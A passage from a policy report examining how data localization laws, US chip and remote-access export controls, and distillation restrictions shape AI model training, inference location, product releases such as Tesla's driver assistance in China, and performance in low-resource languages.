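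Facial recognition is also an unusually favourable case, because labelled pictures of faces are scarce and private, and they closely resemble what the finished product has to recognise. A language model learns mostly from public text and code, which American and Chinese developers can both collect. DeepSeek, whose R1 model brought Chinese AI to worldwide attention in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and had no large consumer platform to supply it with private conversations. Alibaba had such a platform and made more notable models in 2025 than any other Chinese company, but it also had a cloud business, a large engineering staff and cash.

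The protected-market argument also has a timing problem. China blocked Facebook in 2009 and Google moved its search service out of the mainland in 2010, years before the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 required critical operators to store data locally. Censorship and licensing had already given Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent much of their protection from foreign competitors. American developers now add to that protection by not offering their chatbots in mainland China. The protected home market may well have given Chinese technology companies revenue and experience, but data localization deserves little of the credit.

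Protecting a domestic market also does little unless it has companies that can take advantage of the protection. A small country that requires data to be stored domestically may have no local cloud provider, let alone a developer with the money to train models on that data, and its few million users will not generate enough revenue to fund one.

### Russia's strict rules and modest models

Russia is a fairer test than most African countries of whether a protected market can produce leading AI, because it shared many of China's advantages. Yandex had built a search engine that competed with Google, local social networks had tens of millions of users, and Russian universities produced strong mathematicians and programmers. Few countries were better placed to do this when Russia's localization law, passed in 2014, took effect in 2015.

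None of the 20 organisations with the most notable models in 2025 was Russian, and the two European models in Stanford HAI's count came from France and the United Kingdom. In the broader count of all documented models, Canada ranked fifth with 125, so Russia had at most 125. Russian companies do build capable systems. Sber, a state-controlled bank, trained its 702-billion-parameter GigaChat 3 Ultra from scratch and released the weights in November 2025. T-Bank, another large lender, still needed a foreign starting point after ten years of local data storage, and built its T-pro 2.0 model on Qwen 3, a free model from Alibaba.

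Russia's experience is evidence that data localization is not enough to produce frontier models, even alongside strong local platforms, but it is poor evidence that localization held Russia back. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted chip exports to Russia, Nvidia left the country, foreign investment largely stopped and many programmers emigrated. Any one of these would have hurt a frontier developer more than a requirement to store customer records in Russia.

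### Other barriers that act at the same time

China, too, faces several barriers at once, most of them imposed by the United States. They apply to different things and on different grounds, so they can be separated from data rules, at least in theory.

| Barrier | What brings it into force | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data localization and transfer rules | Where and from whom a company collected the data | Movement of records |
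| Chip export controls (China, since October 2022) | Where a chip is going, who will use it and for what | Hardware |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Where the customer or its parent has its headquarters | Rented computing power |
| US directive on Anthropic's models (June 2026) | The user's nationality | Use of a finished model |
| Terms and safeguards against distillation | What the user does with the answers | Model outputs as training data |

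Chip controls stopped Chinese companies from importing Nvidia's best chips, so they rented them in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from using remote computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the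 length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, while a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among sites that work as one. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users.

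Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). They also said that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, had missed its November target for a model of roughly three trillion parameters, and that the chip rule could delay the release until 2027. They made these forecasts a week after the rule took effect. Z.AI had meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

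China has some of the world's strictest limits on exporting personal information, yet its developers have relied on foreign data centres to train models. They may have secured approvals, but the simpler explanation is that they train mostly on public text, code and synthetic material, which those limits hardly affect. The American rule targets the same training runs by controlling the chips, and it applies whether or not the data include personal information.

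Z.AI's delay was also partly due to American developers getting better at preventing distillation, in which one company trains its model on answers from another's. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes an example of distillation. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from o1, an expensive OpenAI model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to improve one of Alibaba's models.

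Sources disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts may be self-interested, since Washington is building a case for restrictions and the developers' associates have reputations to defend. The reported delays suggest that distillation is more than a minor convenience, but China's progress on chip efficiency and model design is hard to explain as copying.

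Distillation trains one model on another's answers. Data localization barely affects it, because the answers travel into China and usually contain no personal records. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts restrict the use of their models' answers in competing models. The American rule on bulk sensitive data would cover the answers only if they exposed enough people's private details.

The United States has also restricted the use of finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski, computer scientists at the University of Surrey, link the order to reports of a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.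 The department exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and foreign users regained access to Fable, the more widely available model, on 1 July.

A data residency agreement would not have helped a company in Frankfurt during those weeks. Even if its records and the servers running the model were in Germany, the developer still had to stop the service. A government that localizes data to reduce foreign leverage gains some control over records, but this does not give it any control over the supply of frontier models.

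The November rule may be an unusually good test of which barriers matter. China's data laws did not change when the rule took effect, so if Chinese model releases slow sharply over the next year, data rules are unlikely to be the reason. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of losing rented chips from that of tighter safeguards against distillation, which arrived at nearly the same time.

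### Inference moves more easily than training

Data rules most clearly affect where companies run models, because copying a finished model to another data centre is far cheaper than building a second training cluster there.

The main cloud companies let customers choose where their requests are processed. Microsoft lets business customers choose whether their requests may go to data centres anywhere, only to those within a zone such as the EU, or only to a single region. Amazon offers similar groupings for the models it hosts, including pairs of sites within Japan and within Australia. Google offers both regional services and a global one, which may send a request wherever there is spare capacity. In November 2025 Microsoft also announced that, by the end of 2026, its Copilot assistant would process requests domestically for customers in 15 countries, including India, Japan, South Africa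 and the United Arab Emirates.

Storing data in a country does not guarantee that it is processed there. When OpenAI expanded its residency options in November 2025, business customers in places such as India, South Korea and Britain could have their ChatGPT conversations stored in their own country. The company still ran the model elsewhere for them, and at that time guaranteed the location of ChatGPT inference only in the United States. For a hospital under a strict localization law, where the data is processed decides whether it may use the product.

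Keeping inference in one place costs modestly more. In early 2026 Anthropic charged 10% extra for regional instead of global processing of its newer models on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and for keeping requests to its own service within the United States. In the simple model of a firm's computing costs, when the local price is 10% above the foreign one, a lot of work moves home and the total amount of work falls only slightly. There is no comparable price list for frontier training.

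Laws are only part of the reason for these options. Users get faster answers from nearby servers, and many customers feel more comfortable keeping their data close. Microsoft's 15 countries include the United States, which has no general localization law, and Anthropic's first regional option for its own service was also the United States. Without any data rules, providers probably would still have spread their inference servers fairly widely, but with fewer guarantees about which server handles a request.

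Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar distinction in assessing how independent a smaller state can be in AI. They think it can control inference, deployment and data, but that nearly everyone will be unable to train frontier models at the leaders' pace, with the cost of a leading model growing two to three and a half times each year. They recommend running open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to American models. That hedge works only if developers keep releasing open-weight models, and most of the best now come from China, which could also restrict access.

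Countries without AI chips have the fewest choices. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes their usual options as sending data to a foreign provider or running a limited model on ordinary servers. A strict localization law rules out the first option. A clinic there can still download a small open-weight model and keep every record on its own machine, but its doctors get a weaker assistant than a colleague in Frankfurt who pays the 10%.

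## Products that were retrained or delayed at a border

A company can copy a finished model into a country cheaply, but some products also have to be trained on data collected there. Tesla's cars run their driving model on board, without sending data abroad. To improve the model for China, Tesla needs video of Chinese roads, but Chinese rules kept that video in the country. Meta and TikTok also changed how they trained a product because of data rules, though neither faced an ordinary localization law.

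| Product | Data at issue | What the company turned to | Where it trained | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance in China | Video from cars in China | Public street videos and simulation | United States; a Chinese centre opened in February 2026 | City driving released and suspended in 2025, released again in December 2026 |
| Meta's AI assistant in the EU | Adults' public posts | Its other training data | No move required | Launch postponed until March 2025 |
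| TikTok's feed in the United States | Americans' viewing data | The same data, kept from ByteDance | Oracle's American cloud | No delay to a product |

### Tesla's driver assistance in China

Tesla's most advanced driver-assistance system, called Full Self-Driving (FSD) in the United States, requires constant supervision by a driver. It learns to imitate human drivers from video clips. FSD needs at least a million clips to perform acceptably, and preferably 1.5 million, according to a commentary by a think tank affiliated with China's state news agency, translated in Geopolitechs' *Think Tank Affiliated with Xinhua News Agency*. About 1.7 million of Tesla's 7 million cars were in China, so Tesla could not use footage from roughly a quarter of its fleet in its American training centres.

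Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would store data from all cars sold in mainland China within the country, and it completed a data centre in Shanghai that October (林, 2026, *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*). Chinese rules on car data took effect the same month. They class street video that shows faces or number plates as "important data", so a company needs a security assessment to export it. Footage tied to exact locations may also count as mapping, which China restricts on security grounds.

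Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, went to Beijing in April 2024 to seek permission for FSD. Fan (2025) reports in *Tesla prepares to deploy long-awaited self driving features in China* that Tesla reached a mapping and navigation deal with the Chinese company Baidu and met China's data-handling requirements. But meeting those requirements did not give Tesla permission to send its training video abroad.

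In January 2025 Musk told investors that China would not let the video leave the country and that "the U.S. government won't let us do training in China" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk's dream of Tesla robotaxis has been stymied in China*). He didn't name the American rule. The think tank's commentary points to controls on Nvidia's best chips, more than 100,000 of which power Tesla's main training cluster in Texas. MacroPolo's *Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the resulting choice between better chips abroad and better data in China. Under the data rule alone, Tesla could have built a comparable cluster in Shanghai.

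Tesla instead collected videos of Chinese streets from the internet and used them to train in simulation. These were a poor substitute for its own footage, because a Tesla records several views at once along with what the driver does, while an online clip usually has one view and no record of the steering or pedals. Musk gave bus lanes as an example of what made China difficult. Cars may use them only at certain hours, and drivers who enter at other times automatically get a ticket.

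On 25 February 2025 Tesla released assisted driving on city streets to Chinese customers who had bought the 64,000-yuan package. It could change lanes, recognise traffic lights and turn at junctions, but many owners complained that it fell short of what Musk had promised. Tesla began a month's free trial in March but halted it early. The wider rollout also stopped, pending regulatory approval, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). This was stricter than the formal rules suggested, since Geopolitechs had reported at the time of the release that carmakers only had to register updates to supervised systems and needed full approval only for more autonomous ones.

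In February 2026 Grace Tao, a Tesla vice-president, confirmed that an AI training centre was operating in China. The centre is in Lingang, a district of Shanghai, according to the technology news site TechNode. Electrek's *Tesla now has AI training capability in China* says it allowed Tesla to train on video from its own Chinese cars. Tao called the computing power sufficient but gave no figure, and it is unclear how Tesla dealt with the American limit Musk had described.

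Tesla released the upgraded system in China on 4 December 2026, under the name Tesla Assisted Driving. It handles junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps under supervision, but drivers must take over at toll stations. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) reports that only selected cars with Tesla's newer AI4 computer can receive it, and that the release does not show that China has granted the broader approval Musk is seeking. Tesla had opened city-street driving to all North American buyers of the package in November 2022, about four years earlier.

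### How much of Tesla's delay the data rule explains

Nobody has published a measured comparison of the Chinese and American versions of Tesla's driving software. Geopolitechs judged the February 2025 Chinese release less advanced and blamed too little training on Chinese roads and poor adaptation to local traffic law. That judgment is plausible, but it is based on the list of features and owners' reactions. Tesla's American safety figures are not a sound baseline, because Reuters has reported that the company exaggerated them.

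One Chinese test suggests the missing data did less harm on motorways. In July 2025 the car website Dongchedi put more than 30 models through staged hazards, and two Teslas did best on the motorway course, passing five of six scenarios. Musk pointed out that they did this without local training data. But motorways vary less between countries than city streets do, and six scenarios are too few to rank the systems reliably. A better test would run the American and Chinese software on the same Chinese streets and count how often the driver had to intervene.

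The data rule clearly affected what Tesla trained on and probably explains why it built the Lingang centre, but it explains the release date less well. Since 2024, Musk has set or hinted at a series of target dates for Chinese approval, and none has been met. Ten months passed between the announcement that the centre was running and the December release. Tesla may have needed some of that time for training, but in the spring its finance chief was still hoping for approval by the third quarter.

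Regulatory approval can delay the product for years even without a Chinese-style localization rule. European rules let driving data leave under certain conditions, yet Tesla was still waiting for EU-wide approval in December 2026. If China had let Tesla export the video in 2021, the company would probably have had better software to submit, but it would still have needed the regulator's consent.

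Chinese carmakers had their data and their engineers in the same country. BYD and brands backed by Huawei extended assisted driving to city streets while Tesla waited, and BYD began including some features at no extra cost in February 2025. Tesla's Chinese sales fell 15% in the first ten months of 2026, while overall electric car sales in China fell 4.7%. The delay may have contributed, as may Tesla's prices and ageing range of cars.

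The United States also restricts Chinese cars. A January 2025 Commerce Department rule bans connected passenger vehicles that contain certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with model year 2027, and extends the ban to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. MacroPolo expects barriers on both sides to produce two largely separate markets for autonomous driving. Chinese companies have less room to comply with the American rule than Tesla had in China. Tesla could keep its data in Shanghai and train there, but a Chinese supplier cannot avoid the ban by storing its data in the United States, because the ban depends on who controls the supplier.

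### Meta's training on European posts

In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train AI on their public posts, photos and comments. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis and offered a form for objecting. In response, noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, arguing that Meta needed users' consent. The dispute was over whether Meta could train on the data at all, not whether it could move the data to the United States for training, which European law allowed if Meta met the transfer conditions.

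Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Meta's lead privacy regulator in the EU, asked the company to wait, and Meta agreed on 14 June. Meta said that without local information it could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and so could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being. The Irish regulator then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models. In that opinion, issued in December 2024, the EDPB accepted that legitimate interest could justify training in some cases.

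Meta announced in April 2025 that it would go ahead with training AI on adults' public content and people's exchanges with Meta AI, but not on private messages. The Irish regulator said in May that Meta had improved its notices, made objecting easier, given users more time and strengthened its filtering of personal details. The regulator did not formally approve the training, and it required Meta to report on the safeguards by October.

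A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from starting the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025. It found that Meta had a legitimate purpose and could not achieve it as effectively by less intrusive means. In weighing users' interests, it noted that the posts were already public, that Meta would remove identifiers such as names and email addresses, and that users could object or make their posts private. It also rejected the claim that Meta would unlawfully combine data from Facebook and Instagram, because Meta was not linking one person's records across the two services. The court made only a preliminary review of the facts in an urgent proceeding, so its decision did not settle the law for the rest of Europe.

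Meta began training on EU users' public posts on 27 May 2025, eleven months later than planned. During the delay, it could still use public web pages and posts from outside the EU, but these cover some European languages better than others. Posts from Mexico, for example, could partly replace those from Spain, but no comparable population outside the EU writes in Polish or Finnish.

Meta has not published a comparison of models trained with and without the European posts, so their effect on quality is unknown. The timing of the EU launch casts doubt on Meta's claim that it needed the posts. Meta AI arrived there in March 2025, about 18 months after its US launch and two months before training on the posts began. The first European version offered only text chat, in six languages, and Meta said it had not trained the underlying model on EU users' data. The company could evidently release a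 useful product without the posts, so the delay also reflected its own judgement about legal risk and what was worth offering.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its coming open-weight models for images and text from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, but would still release text-only ones. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, barred EU-based companies from using the versions that accept images. No regulator had banned those models. Uncertainty about data law may have delayed European access to them, but Meta also had an interest in showing European politicians what Europe might lose under strict rules.

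### TikTok's American feed

The American law that forced TikTok's restructuring concerned ownership more than storage. Passed in 2024, it banned the app unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, gave up control of the American business. It also barred the two from continuing to cooperate on the recommendation algorithm or making agreements to share data. Congress feared that Beijing could obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. According to an interview in Harvard Law Today, TikTok had agreed before the law passed to partner with the American company Oracle on housing its data and algorithm, so the law does not fully explain where they are now.

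In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* said the venture would "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. Other TikTok companies continued to run advertising, e-commerce and the links that let Americans see foreign videos.

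Chinese controls also influenced the arrangement. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and lets the venture adapt it. According to Fortune (2026), this avoided the need for Beijing's approval, which an outright sale would have required. The venture therefore started with ByteDance's technology, while American law limited ByteDance's access to American data.

A recommendation system learns from what people watch, skip and share to predict what they will want next. "Retraining" one could mean building a new model from American users' behaviour alone or adjusting an existing model, which would probably keep some of what it had learned from users elsewhere. US Senator Markey (2026) asked the venture which recommendation systems it would retrain, on what data and by when. He complained on 29 May that it had published neither a timetable nor a progress report in the four months since the deal.

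The best official evidence that retraining has started is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from July. It says the venture "is" retraining the algorithm, but relies on a March 2026 letter from the venture's chief lawyer. The White House budget director relied on the opinion in August to allow TikTok on government devices again (Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*). Neither document says how much of the system the venture has retrained or when it will finish, and there is no independent public confirmation that retraining is complete.

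There is no good measurement of whether the feed has become better or worse. Researchers led by Benjamin Guinaudeau of Université Laval examined complaints of political censorship soon after the takeover. They found that views collapsed after a server outage and then began to recover, with no sign of systematic suppression in public data, although they could not rule out the removal of small numbers of posts (Michigan Public (2026)). Because of the outage, the drop is weak evidence about the effects of retraining. With about 200 million American users, the venture should have enough data to predict popular tastes. If it has lost access to foreign viewing data, recommendations are more likely to suffer for groups with few American users, such as speakers of less widely spoken languages.

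Keeping the data and training in the United States has not made the venture technically independent. According to Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga*, Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates that derive from ByteDance's intellectual property. A Justice Department official told a court in 2024 that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle expected a review to take three years.

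## How access to regional data affects performance across languages

Meta has never shown how much worse its assistant performed without Europeans' posts, but there is better evidence on how a shortage of training text affects a model's performance in a language. The best models now translate some very rare languages fairly well, while smaller models still fail at them. Most of the missing text is unavailable for reasons other than data law, though a strict law can still leave speakers of a rare language with a worse model.

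### Scores in rare and common languages

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) had 53 models translate the same English sentences into 29 languages and back again. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then compared the results with the originals and rated from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. Their ratings matched those of professional human raters about as well for rare languages as for common ones. The study converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.65 is an average rating of 3.6. The scores below are for the 50 hardest sentences.

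| Language | GPT-4o (2024) | GPT-5.5, high reasoning (2026) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Gemma 4 31B (2026, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Icelandic | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Indonesian | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Maltese | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Tigrinya | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
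| Dzongkha | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Quechua | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Fijian | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

In 2024 GPT-4o could barely translate Tigrinya, spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea, or Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. Two years later GPT-5.5 translated both about as well as it did Finnish. OpenAI's average score rose from 0.38 to 0.74 in the ten languages the study classes as low-resource, and from 0.83 to 0.89 in the nine best-supported languages. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.45 to 0.16. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's gap is 0.23, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on reasoning.

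Progress across the whole field has been slower. Burkert and colleagues fitted a trend through all 53 models and found that the low-resource average rose from 0.33 to 0.51. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found an even wider gap between the leading model and the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 out of 100 on well-resourced languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored only 43.7. The test translates text through several languages in sequence, so errors may accumulate.

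Grammar may explain part of the gap that remains. At least nine of the 29 languages, including Finnish, Indonesian, Basque and Kinyarwanda, use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so a translation into them can obscure who did what. Claude Fable 5 scores 0.78 or lower in all nine, but 0.92 in Maltese, which has far less text on the web than Finnish or Indonesian. Burkert and colleagues warn that their scores can't be used to separate a model's skill from the difficulty of preserving meaning in translation between English and a given language.

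Models are much worse at spotting mistakes than at translating. Burkert and colleagues also asked them to judge sentences that linguists had written to exploit each language's grammar. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36 and the median model about 0. But the linguists kept only sentences that at least two models had misjudged, and on ordinary sentences the models scored between 0.68 and 0.94. Neither task measures safety. Developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026).

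A model can also translate a language well while knowing little about the place where people speak it. Many multilingual tests don't reveal this, because they are translated English exams that a model can answer with facts it learned in English. MultiLoKo, a 2025 benchmark, instead uses questions that people wrote about their own region in 31 languages. On this benchmark, replacing local questions with translated English ones could change a leading model's score in a language by more than 20 points.

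Tests with local questions suggest that the gap is small in well-supported languages and large in some others. In *LAG-MMLU* (2025), whose questions native speakers had checked for cultural relevance, OpenAI's o1 scored 92.8% in English and 88.8% in Latvian. Global PIQA, which uses everyday-reasoning questions that speakers of more than 100 languages wrote themselves, found gaps of up to 37 percentage points for low-resource languages, even though guessing gets half the answers right. The models in both tests have since been replaced, and the jump in translation scores suggests the gaps are now smaller.

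### Public text and how models read it

The amount of text a language has on the web predicts its translation scores well. English makes up 41% of Common Crawl, German 6%, Thai 0.37%, and Fijian and Dzongkha about 0.0001% each. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the logarithm of each language's share and its average score across all the models. The correlation was almost the same within the Indo-European family and outside it, so being related to English doesn't fully explain it.

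The amount of public text in a language depends on more than its number of speakers. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers, but much of the Philippine internet is in English. Maltese has one of the smallest shares of Common Crawl in the study, yet it averages about 0.74, far higher than expected from its share. It is an official EU language, so translators steadily produce public documents in Maltese and other languages side by side.

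Most languages have almost no resources for developing or testing AI. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text, models, tests, grammars and dictionaries available for them. Nearly three-quarters scored below 10. Their inventory also suggests that developers claim to cover more languages than anyone can check. Apertus, a Swiss open-weight model, lists 1,849 languages in its training data, while the widely used translation benchmark Flores-200 covers 204.

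Tokenization adds to the disadvantage. A model reads text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or parts of a character. A tokenizer built mainly for English splits text in other scripts into more tokens, so each request costs more and the model can process less text at a time. Burkert and colleagues found that closely related European languages need about 1.1 times as many tokens per character as English, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean need 2.5 to 4.7 times as many. These figures overstate the extra cost of Chinese because a Chinese character carries more meaning than a Latin letter.

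Khmer needs 2.2 times as many tokens per character as English with Google's tokenizer, but more than ten times as many with Mistral's or Nvidia's. The same Khmer document can therefore cost about six times as much to process with one company's tokenizer as with another's. A developer can fix this without collecting more data from Cambodia.

### What losing half the text costs

Researchers describe the value of extra text with a scaling law, an equation fitted to many training runs:

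L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training tokens. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the runs.

The last term, B / D^b, is the part of the loss due to limited data. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" study estimated b at about 0.28 for mostly English text. Halving the amount of text therefore raises this term by about 21% (2^0.28 ≈ 1.21).

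A 21% rise in the data term doesn't make the whole model 21% worse, and the difference matters most when comparing languages. *ATLAS*, a study by researchers at Google and several universities, ran 774 training experiments and fitted the equation separately to each of six languages (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025). The training text came from MADLAD-400, a dataset drawn from Common Crawl.

| | English | Swahili |
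|---|---|---|
| Unique tokens in the dataset | 2.8 trillion | 0.77 billion |
| Exponent b | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Rise in the data term if half the text is lost | 33% | 20% |
| Data term as a share of total loss | 4% | 84% |
| Rise in total loss | 1% | 17% |

The last two rows apply their equations to a 2-billion-parameter model trained on one pass through all the text. English has so much text that removing half of it would barely raise the model's loss, whereas in Swahili nearly all of the loss comes from a shortage of data. The Swahili figures are rough because the fitted equation sets E to zero, which would mean that a perfect model could predict Swahili without error. The equation therefore probably overstates how much of the loss more data could remove.

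A developer with too little text can train on it several times. Longpre and colleagues calculate how many fresh tokens this is worth. If a language has U unique tokens and the model reads D in total, with D greater than U, the effective amount is

S = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ determines how fast repeated text loses its value. An earlier study of English data implies a λ of about 1/15. At that rate, training on Swahili's 0.77 billion tokens four times would be worth 2.9 billion new tokens, nearly as good as having four times the text. Training on them forty times would be worth 11.5 billion, and further repetition could never raise the total above 12.3 billion.

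Even that is optimistic for larger models, which can start to memorise the text instead of learning from it. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes on the same 200 million tokens of Arabic, repeated up to 100 times. Making the model ten times larger raised its accuracy on simple science questions in Arabic by only two or three percentage points, to about 32%, compared with 25% for guessing.

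### How much another language can help

Adding text in a second language helps more than carefully tuning the training settings. When Jeha and colleagues mixed English into the scarce Arabic text, the largest model's loss in Arabic fell by 12.9%, compared with 3.1% from tuning. Adding English reduced the loss as much as having two to three times as much Arabic text, and it improved results on science questions as much as having up to 13 times as much. But the questions were machine-translated from American ones, so the larger figure partly reflects knowledge the model picked up in English. It would probably be lower for questions about Arab history or law.

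Longpre and colleagues measured such effects for many more languages. They trained one model on 42 billion tokens of a single language. They then trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If the added language made no difference, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens, half of them in the original language. Their transfer score subtracts the number of tokens the mixed model needed from 84 billion, then divides the result by 42 billion. A mixed model that needed 75.6 billion tokens would score +0.2.

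Most pairs scored below zero, meaning that the second language hurt performance. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. In pairs of unrelated languages, often only one helped the other. The researchers measured about 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from experiments that used less compute, so the scores for rarer languages are less certain.

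These results seem to conflict with the large benefit that English brought to Arabic. The difference is probably because Jeha and colleagues made Arabic artificially scarce, so English text replaced a hundredth reading of the same Arabic sentences. A model with plenty of fresh text gains less from a second language. Larger models also have less interference between languages. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer could serve four times as many languages, without losing quality in any of them, by making its model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would then need 32% less text because, on balance, training on one language improves performance in the others.

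Suppose a language has 0.77 billion tokens of public text, as much as Swahili, and that ministries, broadcasters and phone companies hold another 0.77 billion that a localization law keeps in the country. Suppose also that training on a larger related language helps as much as another 0.77 billion tokens would, which is the low end of the benefit Arabic got from English. With Swahili's exponent of 0.26, a foreign developer's options compare as follows.

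| Training text | Effective tokens (billion) | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Public text only | 0.77 | Baseline |
| Public and non-public text | 1.54 | 16% lower |
| Public text and the related language | 1.54 | 16% lower |
| All three | 2.31 | 25% lower |

In this example, the related language exactly makes up for the non-public text, but the law still leaves the developer worse off, since a developer with access to everything could use both. The law raises the data term by 20% without the related language and by 11% with it. If the related language were worth twice as much, the rise would be 8%.

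The example probably overstates the law's harm to most languages, because few small countries have as much usable private text as public text, but it may understate how useful that private text is. A model can learn grammar and general knowledge from a related language, but not how patients in one country describe their symptoms or what its courts have decided. Some languages also have no close relative with a lot of text. Swahili's closest relatives have even less text than it does, so a model's performance in Swahili depends mostly on what it can learn from English.

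### Which missing text a data law holds back

The amount of public text in a language has little to do with how strictly its speakers' governments regulate data. MADLAD-400 contains 705 billion tokens of Russian, nearly twice as much as French, even though Russia has required local storage of personal data since 2015. It contains only 7.9 billion tokens of Hindi, although Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers in India, which lets most data leave the country. China's rules are stricter than India's, yet the dataset has 16 times as much Chinese as Hindi.

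For most languages, the missing text was never written down or digitised. Tech Policy Press' *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing It Is Being Rebranded* describes a study that attributes poor results in languages such as Hausa, Wolof and Kinyarwanda to decades of underinvestment in digital infrastructure, not to the complexity of the languages. The title is too pessimistic about the best models, given how far their translation scores have risen, but the diagnosis fits the evidence on web text. Repealing a localization law would not make more text available in a language whose newspapers exist only on paper.

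Publishers also withhold text by telling crawlers not to collect it. The developers of Apertus applied these opt-outs even to pages collected before the publisher objected, and estimated that this removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of their text in other languages. With an exponent of 0.28, losing 4% of the text raises the data term by about 1%. The effect could be much worse for a language in which a single newspaper or broadcaster publishes most of the good text.

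Some communities restrict their data because they want to decide who profits from their language. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read sentences aloud, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. It used the recordings to build a Māori speech recognition system that it says transcribes with 92% accuracy. It keeps the data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires any use to benefit Māori, and it has refused to sell the recordings to large technology companies.

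This differs from localization because Te Hiku could let a university in Hawaii use the recordings and turn away a company in Auckland, whereas a localization law would do the reverse. Te Hiku's control is also limited to the data it holds. OpenAI trained its 2022 speech model Whisper on more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori without needing Te Hiku's archive. New Zealand's privacy law, which puts conditions on sending personal data abroad, did not prevent this.

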